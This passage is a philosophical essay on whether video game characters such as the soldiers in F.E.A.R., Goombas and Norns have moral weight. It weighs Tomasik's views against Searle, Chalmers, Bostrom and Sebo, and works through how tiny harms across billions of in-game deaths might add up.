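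Tomasik says that caring only about the monitoring is like caring about a team's manager but not its workers. He suspects we do this because monitoring is the part we notice when we look inward. He also describes a patient who had surgery to disconnect her brain's hemispheres. When only her right hemisphere receives the image of an object, she says she can't see it, because speech depends mostly on the left. But she can reach for it with the hand that her right hemisphere controls. Tomasik finds it implausible that only the half that can talk is conscious.

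The comparison with a team is unfair to the other side. Ignoring the workers seems wrong to us because each of them has feelings, but the dispute is about whether the other four components matter without feeling. A patient under general anaesthetic is a better test. Her heart rate may jump when the surgeon cuts her, so her body is still reacting to the injury, but most of us would say that the anaesthetist has spared her what is bad about being cut.

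Split-brain cases show that someone may have experiences she can't report, which is a good objection to treating speech as the test of consciousness. But if we care about the right hemisphere, it is probably because we think it sees or feels something, so we are still looking for feeling.

The term "subjective feeling" in the last row of the table is also ambiguous. If it means only keeping track of one's own state, a count of hit points is a crude version of it, as is a car's fuel gauge. If it means that being in that state feels like something, a count of hit points may not be even a slight form of it.

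### Whether there is a fact about feeling

Tomasik would reject this last distinction. He thinks that once we have described everything the program does, there is no further fact about whether it feels anything, and we only have to decide how well the word "conscious" fits.

In his 2014 paper on reinforcement learning, Tomasik argues that if the mind were separate from the brain, it would be hard to explain why a blow from a baseball bat knocks you out. He concludes that there are only physical processes, and that "conscious" is a label we put on some of them, much as we call some pieces of furniture "tables". No single feature makes something a table, and two people can disagree about whether a tree stump is one without either being wrong about its physical properties.

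One can accept the first half of this argument without the second. Water is physical too, but whether a glass contains water isn't up to us. Feeling may be a particular process in the brain, as water is a particular substance. If so, the soldier's program either has that process or lacks it, and using the word "feeling" more broadly would not give the soldier any feelings.

Tomasik also appeals to evolution. If consciousness switched on suddenly, two completely unconscious parents must at some point have had a fully conscious child, although children differ only slightly from their parents. This is a good argument against a sudden jump to full consciousness, but a weaker one for a trace of consciousness in everything. The first conscious animal might have had only the faintest experience, and its parents none. Even if the change was so gradual that no animal was clearly the first, some things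 could still have no consciousness at all.

Tomasik's reply to the case for zero depends on his view that there is no fact of the matter about sentience. If there is a fact, the soldier may lack feeling, and in that case the other four components of emotion would not give him moral weight. Tomasik more or less concedes this. He says that if we define sentience by objective criteria, how much of it something has becomes a factual question, but that most of us use the word to mean whatever about experience matters morally.

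His view creates a problem for him as well. If there is no fact about whether the soldier feels anything, nobody can ever discover whether the soldier's weight is zero or above zero.

### The falling stone

The philosopher John Searle thinks that views like Tomasik's lead to absurdity. He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, such as a thirsty person's desire for water, from "as-if" intentionality, which we ascribe metaphorically when we say that a lawn is thirsty. He says that the nerves in the gut, sometimes called a second brain, likewise only seem to perceive and decide things.

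If we deny this distinction, Searle argues, we will find goals everywhere, because everything in nature behaves regularly. A stone that someone drops falls a distance of

S = ½gt²

in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. We could say that the stone follows this rule because it wants to reach the centre of the earth. Searle thinks that this is plainly false, so the distinction must be real.

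Tomasik agrees that denying the distinction implies that the stone has a goal, but he accepts this. He thinks the stone's goal differs from a person's only in degree, and says that one of the main points of his own essay is the one Searle has outlined.

This view is consistent, and more plausible than it sounds, because Tomasik can still rank the soldier far above the stone. The soldier looks for another way in if the player blocks a door, whereas a stone that lands on a ledge stays there even if rolling slightly to one side would let it fall further.

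However, Tomasik doubts that being good at reaching a goal is what makes the goal matter. Someone might long to discover the ultimate laws of physics but be unable to learn first-grade maths, and a widow may want above all to see her husband again. Their desires don't seem to matter less because they can't fulfil them. Likewise, it would be unfair to treat the stone differently just because it is bad at falling. A better reason to treat it differently is that its supposed desire shows only in its fall, while the widow's desire also shows in her memories, plans and grief.

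Many programs and organisations fall between the soldier and the stone. Besides query optimizers, Tomasik mentions search engines, which look for the results most likely to satisfy the user, and corporations, which act on something like beliefs about how to make money for their shareholders. He wants readers to realise that they are "signing up for" all of these.

Tomasik even finds a trace of sentience in the simulated city of the 2013 game *SimCity*. The individual citizens are perhaps not much more complicated than water molecules moving through a tree, but the city as a whole has a level of happiness, sends out alerts when buildings catch fire and holds protests when its citizens are upset. He compares the city to a baby that cries when it needs something.

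Corporations are a harder case for the theory than stones. A large company has more than the soldier of every feature that Tomasik thinks should raise a character's weight, except resemblance to an animal. By those standards, it may well rank above an insect too. Bankrupting a company could then be worse than crushing a beetle because of the harm to the company itself, apart from any harm to its employees, though hardly anyone believes this.

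The obvious explanation is that the beetle may feel something and the company doesn't, but Tomasik can't treat feeling as a further fact. He could give more weight to resembling an animal, and he leaves room for this, though he worries that looks may mislead us.

The theory therefore still ranks things, but it no longer separates things that have moral weight from things that don't. If even a stone has a trace of the features that matter, we learn little from the fact that the soldier's weight is above zero. We need to know how much more weight he has than the stone, and that depends entirely on which features we count and how much we care about each.

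Tomasik hesitates to give moral weight to all of physics. He sees some merit in the idea, but says he feels opposed to it because he has too many obligations to more animal-like beings. He also points out that it is unclear what would be good for inanimate matter. If stones want to be as low as possible, most are already about as low as they can get.

### Agency, desire and life

One can believe there is a fact about whether something is conscious and still think that something without consciousness could matter morally. On Sebo's reading, Kagan thinks so, because he treats agency as enough for moral standing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) cites Kagan for a narrower claim, that a being deserves moral consideration if it is conscious and has preferences and desires, even if its experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. An unconscious game character doesn't qualify under that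 claim.

On a broader criterion, some game characters might have a little moral weight. A criterion strict enough to exclude thermostats would presumably also exclude the Goomba and Lakitu, and the soldier in *F.E.A.R.* would be a borderline case. A Norn may have a slightly better claim, because it has several drives and learns how to satisfy them.

Delon's *Agential value* takes up Kagan's idea and treats agency as a source of welfare and moral status in its own right. But not all philosophers who base moral status on agency think agency can exist without feeling. Wilcox's *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* (2020) argues that anything capable of intentional action is also sentient. On Wilcox's view, if the soldier feels nothing, he isn't an agent, however cleverly he fights.

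Another argument starts from the theory of welfare on which your life goes better when you get what you want. Mogensen notes in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness* that this theory is hard to reconcile with the sentience requirement, since it is far from obvious that a being has to be conscious to have its desires satisfied. Peter Singer, who made the sentience requirement famous, once held this theory himself.

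In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply such theories to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to form plans and act on them. They argue that some language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires, and so could have welfare even if they aren't conscious. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that their arguments don't show that welfare is possible without consciousness.

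If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, a game character might qualify when a language agent controls what it does, but would not when a language model only writes its lines. The soldier is harder to judge. He looks for several ways to kill the player, as we would expect of someone who wants the player dead. But his program represents very little of the world, and programmers calling something his goal doesn't show that he wants it.

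Giving unconscious programs a welfare in this way has the strange consequence that a programmer could improve the soldier's life by replacing his goal of killing the player with the goal of standing still. The soldier would then get what he wants almost all the time. We might also doubt that brainwashing a person into wanting very little improves their life, but we can at least ask whether they enjoy their new life. If the soldier enjoys nothing, it is hard to see how the change did him any good.

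Mogensen's conclusion is more restrictive. He thinks satisfying a desire benefits someone only if it involves positive emotion, but also that emotions might occur without consciousness. His view would rule out the soldier unless the soldier's program has something that counts as an emotion.

Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher, goes further than any of these writers. He calls every living organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activity is directed at its own survival and flourishing. Things can be good or bad for an oak regardless of anyone else's interests, so Taylor says it has a good of its own, although it feels nothing. Game characters aren't alive, so as it stands his theory includes the oak but excludes even the Norn. He leaves open whether machines that pursue goals and regulate themselves could have a good of their own. If they could, the Norn would be a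 strong candidate, since it has to eat and fight off simulated bacteria to survive in the game.

The origin of a goal doesn't settle whose good it serves. An oak grows the way it does because that helped its ancestors to reproduce, but we don't conclude that only its genes can benefit. The same reasoning applies to the objection that anything good for a game character is really good for the game. A Reddit commenter whom Tomasik quotes said that enemies try to stay alive because it makes them better obstacles for the player. The soldier's dodging does serve the player's enjoyment, and a soldier who never died would be a design fault, but it doesn't follow that nothing can be good for the soldier.

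*Artificial Persons* (2026) also argues that an AI system could have moral status without being sentient, but it bases that status on the higher capacities traditionally thought to give humans their special dignity. A character with those capacities would have a much higher standing than Tomasik's tiny weight implies. Simple characters such as the soldier lack them, so this argument doesn't support giving them moral status.

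### Conscious characters

Nobody needs any of these theories to give weight to a character that is conscious. In an interview for PC Gamer's *Of course AI NPCs 'can be conscious and can have feelings'*, Chalmers said that if you simulate a human brain on a computer, the result will be a conscious being like us. Lilly (2022), in *Technophilosopher Claims AI Game Characters Have Feelings And Should Have Rights*, quotes him as saying that the lives of such characters would be real and that they would deserve rights. Both headlines make this sound more like a claim about existing games than it is. Chalmers was saying what characters could be like, and his example, a simulated human brain, is nothing like the planner in *F.E.A.R.*

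Tomasik would agree about the simulated brain. In Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he sharply disagrees with Chalmers about what consciousness is, but he accepts one of Chalmers's arguments that a mind need not run on living cells. In the argument, scientists replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would never notice a difference, so it is hard to believe that her experience is fading. Tomasik's own principle is that if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, both versions deserve the same moral weight.

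Chalmers also allows for very small weights. In *Do simulated lives matter?*, he suggests that beings with minimal consciousness, perhaps ants, may have only a minimal moral status. So he and Tomasik could give the same weight to a character that had an ant's experiences. But if a character had no experiences, Tomasik would still give it some weight for its crude goal-seeking, while Chalmers is inclined to give it none.

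### A tiny weight and a tiny chance

Chalmers is inclined to give a game character no moral weight, but he isn't certain. Someone in his position might say there is a one-in-a-million chance that a game character matters as much as a person. Tomasik might say that it certainly matters, but only a millionth as much. People easily confuse the two claims because the expected weight (probability times weight) is a millionth of a person's in both cases.

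Tomasik argues in his 2014 paper that if sentience comes in degrees, present-day learning programs have a very small degree of moral importance. He adds that people who think sentience is all or nothing should still give some probability to these programs having experiences that matter.

The difference becomes clearer with a million characters that all run the same program. If each certainly has a millionth of a person's weight, together they have the weight of one person. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the program feels what a person feels. Since the characters are alike, either they all matter or none of them does. There is a one-in-a-million chance that their total weight is a million people's, and otherwise it is zero. The expected total is still

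1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1

but the possible outcomes are completely different.

The characters run copies of one program, so either all of them matter or none do, and an estimate of their total weight could be badly wrong. If they instead ran a million unrelated programs, each with a separate one-in-a-million chance of mattering, the total would be much less extreme. There would be about a 37 per cent chance that none mattered, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one did, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more did.

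Suppose we can spare either a million identical characters or one person from an equally severe injury. If we go by the expected total, the two choices are equally good, whether each character has a millionth of a person's weight or a one-in-a-million chance of full weight. More cautious rules treat these two cases differently, and which choice counts as cautious depends on the rule.

One kind of caution tries to avoid disasters. A simple way to do this is to square the total harm before averaging, so that a harm twice as large counts as four times as bad. The person's injury then counts as 1. If the characters have a tiny but certain weight, their injuries also count as 1² = 1, so we are still indifferent. If they have a tiny chance of full weight, their injuries count as

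1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000² = 1,000,000

and we should spare the characters without hesitation. Chalmers reasons in this spirit when he says that he would not risk a huge moral disaster by killing the planet of zombies. He adds that a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. By expected weight alone, that choice is exactly a tie, so some extra concern about the worst outcome would tip it towards the zombies.

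Another way to be cautious is to avoid wasting help. If the characters have only a tiny chance of mattering, sparing them will almost certainly help nobody, while sparing the person certainly helps someone. Anyone who wants to be reasonably sure of doing some good will therefore spare the person, and so will someone who ignores very small probabilities, such as those below one in 100,000. But neither has this reason to neglect characters whose weight is tiny but certain, because helping them always does a little good.

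Research on consciousness might be very valuable if we are unsure whether the program feels anything, because a better theory could raise the chance that it does to near certainty or reduce it to almost nothing. But if we have already decided to give the program's crude goal-seeking a millionth of a person's weight, learning that the program feels nothing would not by itself change our minds.

Many people who say that the weight is zero probably mean something closer to "almost certainly zero". Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure that only feeling matters, and is certain that the soldier feels nothing. She gives a 1 per cent chance to a view like Kagan's, on which the soldier's agency would earn him a ten-thousandth of a person's weight. His expected weight for her is

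0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

although she thinks his actual weight is very probably zero. To bring the expected weight down to exactly zero, she would have to be certain about the ethics as well as about the soldier. But by the same reasoning, she could hardly give exactly zero to a query optimizer or a stone either, so this is not much of a victory for the soldier.

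## Adding up harms to many game characters

Tomasik told Matthews that killing game characters begins to add up when tens of millions of people regularly kill thousands of them. He gave no total, but at the low end, ten million players who each kill 1,000 characters would kill 10 billion.

To compare these deaths with the deaths of animals, we need a weight for each. Suppose every character that dies is as complex as a Norn. The rules for turning neuron counts into moral weights then give these totals:

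| Rule | Equivalent cockroach deaths | Equivalent human deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 million | 100 |
| Power, α = 2/5 | about 630 million | about 6.3 million |
| Levelling off, k = 1 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| Equal weight above 100,000 neurons | 0 | 0 |

So the same deaths could be as bad as 10 million human deaths or not bad at all. The power rule gives a total about 30 times higher than the levelling-off rule when measured in cockroach deaths, but a lower total when measured in human deaths, because the levelling-off rule gives a cockroach half a human's weight. If a character has a billionth of a human's weight, roughly the ratio of Tomasik's grain of sand to a boulder, the total is equivalent to ten human deaths.

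Most of the characters that players kill are much simpler than Norns. Suppose 10 million of the deaths, or one in a thousand, are Norns', and the rest are Goombas'. If each Norn has 1/1,000 of a cockroach's weight, the Norns together count for 10,000 cockroaches. If a Goomba has a billionth of a cockroach's weight, all the Goombas together add only about 10 more. But if a Goomba has a hundred-thousandth, they add about 100,000, ten times as much as the Norns. The total may therefore depend mostly on the weight of the simplest characters, which we know least about.

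In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that, apart from testing, a computer runs game characters only while someone is playing, and that they act at about the player's pace. A game also has at most a couple of highly intelligent characters at once, so he expects their number to stay within a small multiple of the number of people.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) estimates that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. Even under the power rule, the ten billion game character deaths in our example equal only one cockroach death for every 16 billion insects alive. This fits Tomasik's view that game violence isn't among the most pressing ethical problems.

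The limit disappears once games run without players. A company that trained its characters by running 10,000 copies of a game at 100 times normal speed would produce as much play as a million people playing around the clock. Tomasik thinks that if some program matters because of numbers, it is more likely to be one that works silently, in bulk and at very high speed. The branch predictor, the circuit that guesses a program's next step, is a good candidate. One that made 10 million wrong guesses a second would match our ten billion deaths in under 17 minutes.

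### Leaving out minor pains

Some people think that very minor pains shouldn't count towards a total, however many there are. On this view, if a game character's death is that minor, ten billion such deaths still add up to nothing. Tomasik isn't sure whether to ignore minor pains, but argues that characters' deaths should count either way.

He compares two ways of adding. Let w be a being's moral weight, S its suffering on its own scale, and T a cutoff that suffering must exceed to count:

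- **Cutoff before weighting:** add w × S for every being whose S is above T.
- **Cutoff after weighting:** add w × S for every being whose w × S is above T.

Suppose a character has a weight of 0.001, its death scores 100 on its own scale, and the cutoff is 10. If we apply the cutoff before weighting, the death passes because 100 is above 10, and it counts for 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If we apply the cutoff after weighting, the death counts for nothing because 0.1 is below 10. Ten billion such deaths therefore total one billion under the first method and zero under the second.

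Both methods give the same answer for a person with a weight of 1, but they give different answers again for beings that matter more than we do. A post-human with a weight of 1,000 might prick her finger, a harm that scores 1 on her own scale. If we apply the cutoff before weighting, we ignore the prick, but if we apply it after, the prick counts for 1,000, ten times as much as a human death that scores 100.

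That result looks absurd if the post-human barely notices the prick. It would make sense if her weight of 1,000 meant that she felt everything 1,000 times as strongly as we do, because the prick would then be agony. So whether to apply the cutoff before or after weighting depends on what a weight means. If a character has a low weight because its pain is mild, its death is like a pinprick, and we should apply the cutoff after weighting. If it has a low weight because it is simple, even though its pain is severe, we should apply the cutoff before weighting.

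Tomasik takes the second view because he thinks a character's death is intense but not rich. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats as open the related question of whether pains of the same intensity can differ in how conscious they are.

Tomasik argues that the death is intense because the character would trade away almost anything to avoid it, if it were clever enough to consider the trade. But a cleverer soldier in *F.E.A.R.* would want whatever his programmers gave him reason to want. They could make him dread death or be indifferent to it. The existing soldier dodges bullets either way, so his dodging doesn't tell us which cleverer version to use in judging how bad his death is. Tomasik suggests that some characters that learn from rewards might be able to make such trades themselves, which would be much better evidence.

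Applying the cutoff before weighting also makes it useless for very simple systems. If a branch predictor can only be right or wrong, each wrong guess is the worst outcome on its scale and passes any cutoff. The cutoff would then exclude a person's stubbed toe but include billions of wrong guesses, which someone who wants to ignore trivial harms would presumably want to ignore first.

### Pinpricks, torture and C. S. Lewis

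A more general objection is that small harms can't add up to outweigh a great one. Many people feel that no number of pinpricks could be as bad as torture. Tomasik sympathises with this view but also describes an argument against it. Thousands of pricks with a 2 mm pin seem worse than one prick with a 3 mm pin, thousands with a 3 mm pin seem worse than one with a 4 mm pin, and so on up to a stab with a sword. If 1,000 pricks are enough at each step, then after ten steps, 10³⁰ pricks with a 2 mm pin are worse than one stab with a 12 mm pin.

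To resist the argument, we have to reject one of its steps. Tomasik suggests how this might be reasonable. A brain might run one process when fewer than 1,000 pain neurons are firing and a completely different, much worse one at 1,000, so a slightly thicker pin could make a big difference.

Even if the worse pain is a million times as bad as the milder one, a few million of the milder pains still outweigh it. To block the argument, the worse pain has to be so bad that no number of the milder pains could match it, and a change in how the brain works doesn't show that it is.

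Even if the objection succeeds, small harms may still add up among themselves. Someone can believe that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture and still think that a million pinpricks are worse than ten. On this view, ten billion character deaths would matter more than one but could never outweigh a person's agony.

C. S. Lewis went further and denied that suffering adds up. In *The Problem of Pain*, which Reducing Suffering quotes, he writes that there is "no such thing as a sum of suffering, for no one suffers it". He argues that once one person is suffering as much as a person can, a million fellow sufferers add no more pain.

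Tomasik first replies that a total doesn't have to be something anyone feels. When we say that two people's suffering is twice as bad as one person's, we only mean that we want to care twice as much. This seems right, since nobody feels the total number of deaths in an earthquake, but we still have reason to prevent the deadlier of two earthquakes. The reply shows that adding makes sense, but not that twice as many victims deserve exactly twice the concern, which Tomasik simply finds obvious.

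He next replies that Lewis's argument would also rule out adding up one person's suffering over time, since nobody feels a lifetime of pain all at once. If only the worst moment counts, a century of agony at an intensity of 99 is better than one minute at 100 followed by death, yet hardly anyone would choose the century.

Lewis could answer that the same person lives through the whole century and remembers it, whereas nobody lives through the pain of a million people. But memory can't be what makes the century so bad. If a drug made the victim forget each minute as it passed, he would feel less dread, but we would still think the century far worse than the minute. I find this the strongest of Tomasik's replies, since it applies to anyone who cares how long pain lasts.

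Tomasik also argues that an individual is no more real than a group, because both are ways of describing large collections of particles. He imagines wiring a whole community's brains together until even Lewis would call them one individual, then gradually weakening the connections. There may be no exact point at which they become many again, but we can still tell one individual from many in clear cases, just as we can tell noon from midnight without an exact point at which day becomes night. Two characters on consoles in different countries have no connection at all, so it is implausible to call them parts of one sufferer. Tomasik's other replies don't depend on this argument.

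### What counts as one character

Adding up harms to game characters requires counting the characters, and it isn't obvious how to do that. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* use the same planner, and many other characters and objects in a game share code for movement and for drawing on the screen. A commenter objected to Tomasik that essentially one entity runs all the characters, so their deaths are meaningless. Tomasik replied that all animals belong to one world, and their deaths aren't meaningless. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open how many characters to count.

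In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) suggests a better test, although he is writing about conscious minds in general. He counts two minds instead of one when insulation splits a computer's wires lengthwise, because each half can then respond to its own inputs independently. By this standard, soldiers who share code are mostly separate. Each has his own position, hit points and plan, and shooting one doesn't reduce the others' hit points. They may receive new orders as a squad, so they aren't fully independent.

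The test can also count more characters than players see. In some online strategy games, every player's computer runs the whole battle from the same list of commands. With eight players, eight computers calculate each soldier's death. The players see one soldier die, but there seem to be eight deaths, because each separate computer could run the battle alone.

This raises the main question of Bostrom's paper, whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He argues that they have two, because if they shared one, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain, since the copy would add no pain. He adds that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. If identical brains shared one experience, nothing we did in such a universe could cause any new pain.

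Exact copies, which are only hypothetical for people, are common among game characters. Two Goombas that start in the same place and meet the same obstacles can go through exactly the same states. Suppose our ten billion deaths include only a million different sequences of states, and each death has 1/1,000 of the weight of a cockroach's. Counting identical deaths only once would reduce the total from the equivalent of 10 million cockroach deaths to 1,000. Bostrom's argument about copying pain suggests that we should count every death. It would be strange if the first player to shoot a soldier in a certain way did some harm, but everyone who later did exactly the same did none.

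This doesn't mean Bostrom thinks Goombas have experiences. He assumes a computer running a very complex program could have them, but says that what a single logic gate does is far too simple.

Bostrom also argues that there can be a fraction of an experience. His example is a computer built to run a program for a mind, with unreliable parts that happen, by luck, to do everything correctly. If the parts are only slightly unreliable, the computer seems to be running the program. If they respond completely at random, it isn't running anything, even if the results happen to match. Between these extremes, he suggests, there might be 0.85 of a mind. Its pain feels the same as a whole mind's, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

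This gives a low weight a third possible meaning, that a character has a thousandth of an experience that feels terrible, rather than a mild pain or a simple mind. A rule that ignores minor pains should then still count the character's death, and a thousand such deaths would contain as much pain as one complete experience. However, in Bostrom's argument, fractions of experiences come from unreliable or partly separated hardware. A games console is very reliable, so his argument gives no reason to think that its characters have them.

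Characters that come back to life complicate the count further. Tomasik compares this to the way a dead person's atoms end up in other living things, which doesn't make the death matter less. The comparison is weak because the atoms don't bring the person back, while the characters, as Tomasik notes, return with their original identity. If death is bad because it ends a life, a character that reappears ten seconds later has lost very little, and our total could fall almost to zero. If injury is what matters, coming back only lets the player injure the character again. Tomasik thinks suffering is the main objection to game violence, so he should count injuries. If each enemy takes three hits to kill, 10 billion deaths involve 30 billion injuries.

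In *SimCity*, it is unclear whether to count the citizens, the city or both. Suppose there are 10,000 citizens with a weight of 1 each, and the city has a weight of 1,000. The total could be 10,000, 1,000 or 11,000. Counting both seems to count some of the good twice, since the city's happiness depends on its citizens' happiness. But counting only the citizens leaves out the way the city works as a unit, which was Tomasik's reason for seeing a trace of sentience in it. He also suggests that the player and the game might form one larger system. He has no solution, though he suspects that the smaller parts account for much of the total.

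### When simple beings outnumber everyone else

If tiny weights add up, a large enough number of very simple beings will outweigh all humans and animals. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) examines this problem for classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.

The name is a pun on the repugnant conclusion, a problem posed by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose we can create either a million people with a million units of pleasure each, or two million people with 999,999 units each. The larger population seems better, since it has twice as many people and they are almost as happy. But if we repeat this reasoning, each time doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end up preferring an enormous number of people with one unit each to a million very happy ones.

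Sebo replaces the barely happy people with ants. If a huge population of ants had more pleasure in total than a small population of humans, utilitarianism implies that we should create the ants, other things being equal. Sebo uses the term "Pascal's bugging" for the same reasoning applied to beings that are very unlikely to feel anything, as long as there are enough of them. The reasoning also implies that enough tiny harms will together be worse than any single great one.

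Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects can feel only a millionth as much as a person, together they can feel as much as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the number alive. They also imagine a runaway trolley that will kill either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. If each ant counts for a millionth of a person, the colony counts for ten people.

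How soon games would reach this point depends on the weighting rule. Under the proportional rule, 100 million Norns equal one person, so Norns would outweigh humanity only if there were more than 100 million of them for each person on Earth. Under the power rule, only about 1,600 Norns equal one person. In a strategy game, 1,600 soldiers as complex as Norns would then together have about as much moral weight as the player. I think this gives us more reason to distrust the power rule for game characters than to worry about the soldiers.

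Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory. He points out that our intuitions about it may be biased because we are used to populations of beings like us. Much larger beings might see a world full of humans as a vast number of beings with barely any welfare each.

He expects that in practice we can often still put humans first, because we know little about how to give insects good lives, and humanity has to survive and learn more before it can help other beings on a large scale. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that these reasons are temporary. They also note that some readers will find the conclusion so absurd that they reject whichever assumptions lead to it, and they don't say which response is right. Our ignorance about how to help insects gives us little reason to put humans ahead of game characters, because a developer who wanted to spare a soldier could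 change the soldier's program.

Spears and Budolfson (2021) prove in *Repugnant conclusions* that, on their broader definitions, any plausible way of ranking populations leads to some version of the repugnant conclusion. If they are right, such a result is no reason to reject the view that the greatest total is best, or any other theory, in favour of a rival. Their proof doesn't show that game characters have any moral weight to add up.

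A complexity threshold for moral weight would stop harms to game characters from adding up, because each character would have no weight. But a tiny difference in complexity could then decide whether billions of deaths matter. Enough insects could also still outweigh us unless we set the threshold above them, and to make sure that no animals could ever outweigh us, we would have to set it just below humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to put ourselves just above the threshold and deny that any future being could be above a higher one.

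A steeper rule makes the total smaller, but not zero. If a Norn has a millionth of a cockroach's weight, ten billion Norn deaths equal 10,000 cockroach deaths instead of 10 million. But a thousand times as many Norns would bring the total back to 10 million. If a rule gives each character a fixed weight above zero, a large enough number of them will outweigh us, however steep the rule is.

To rule that out without a threshold, we have to change how we add harms. We could say that no number of character deaths ever outweighs a human death. But we can imagine a long series of beings from a person to a Norn, each only slightly simpler than the one before. Somewhere in the series, we would have to say that no number of deaths of one kind of being could outweigh the death of a single being that is only slightly more complex.

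Or we could cap the total, so that each extra death adds less than the one before and all of them together never count for more than, say, one human death, however many games people play. But then sparing a soldier matters less on a day when many other people are playing, although nothing about the soldier has changed.
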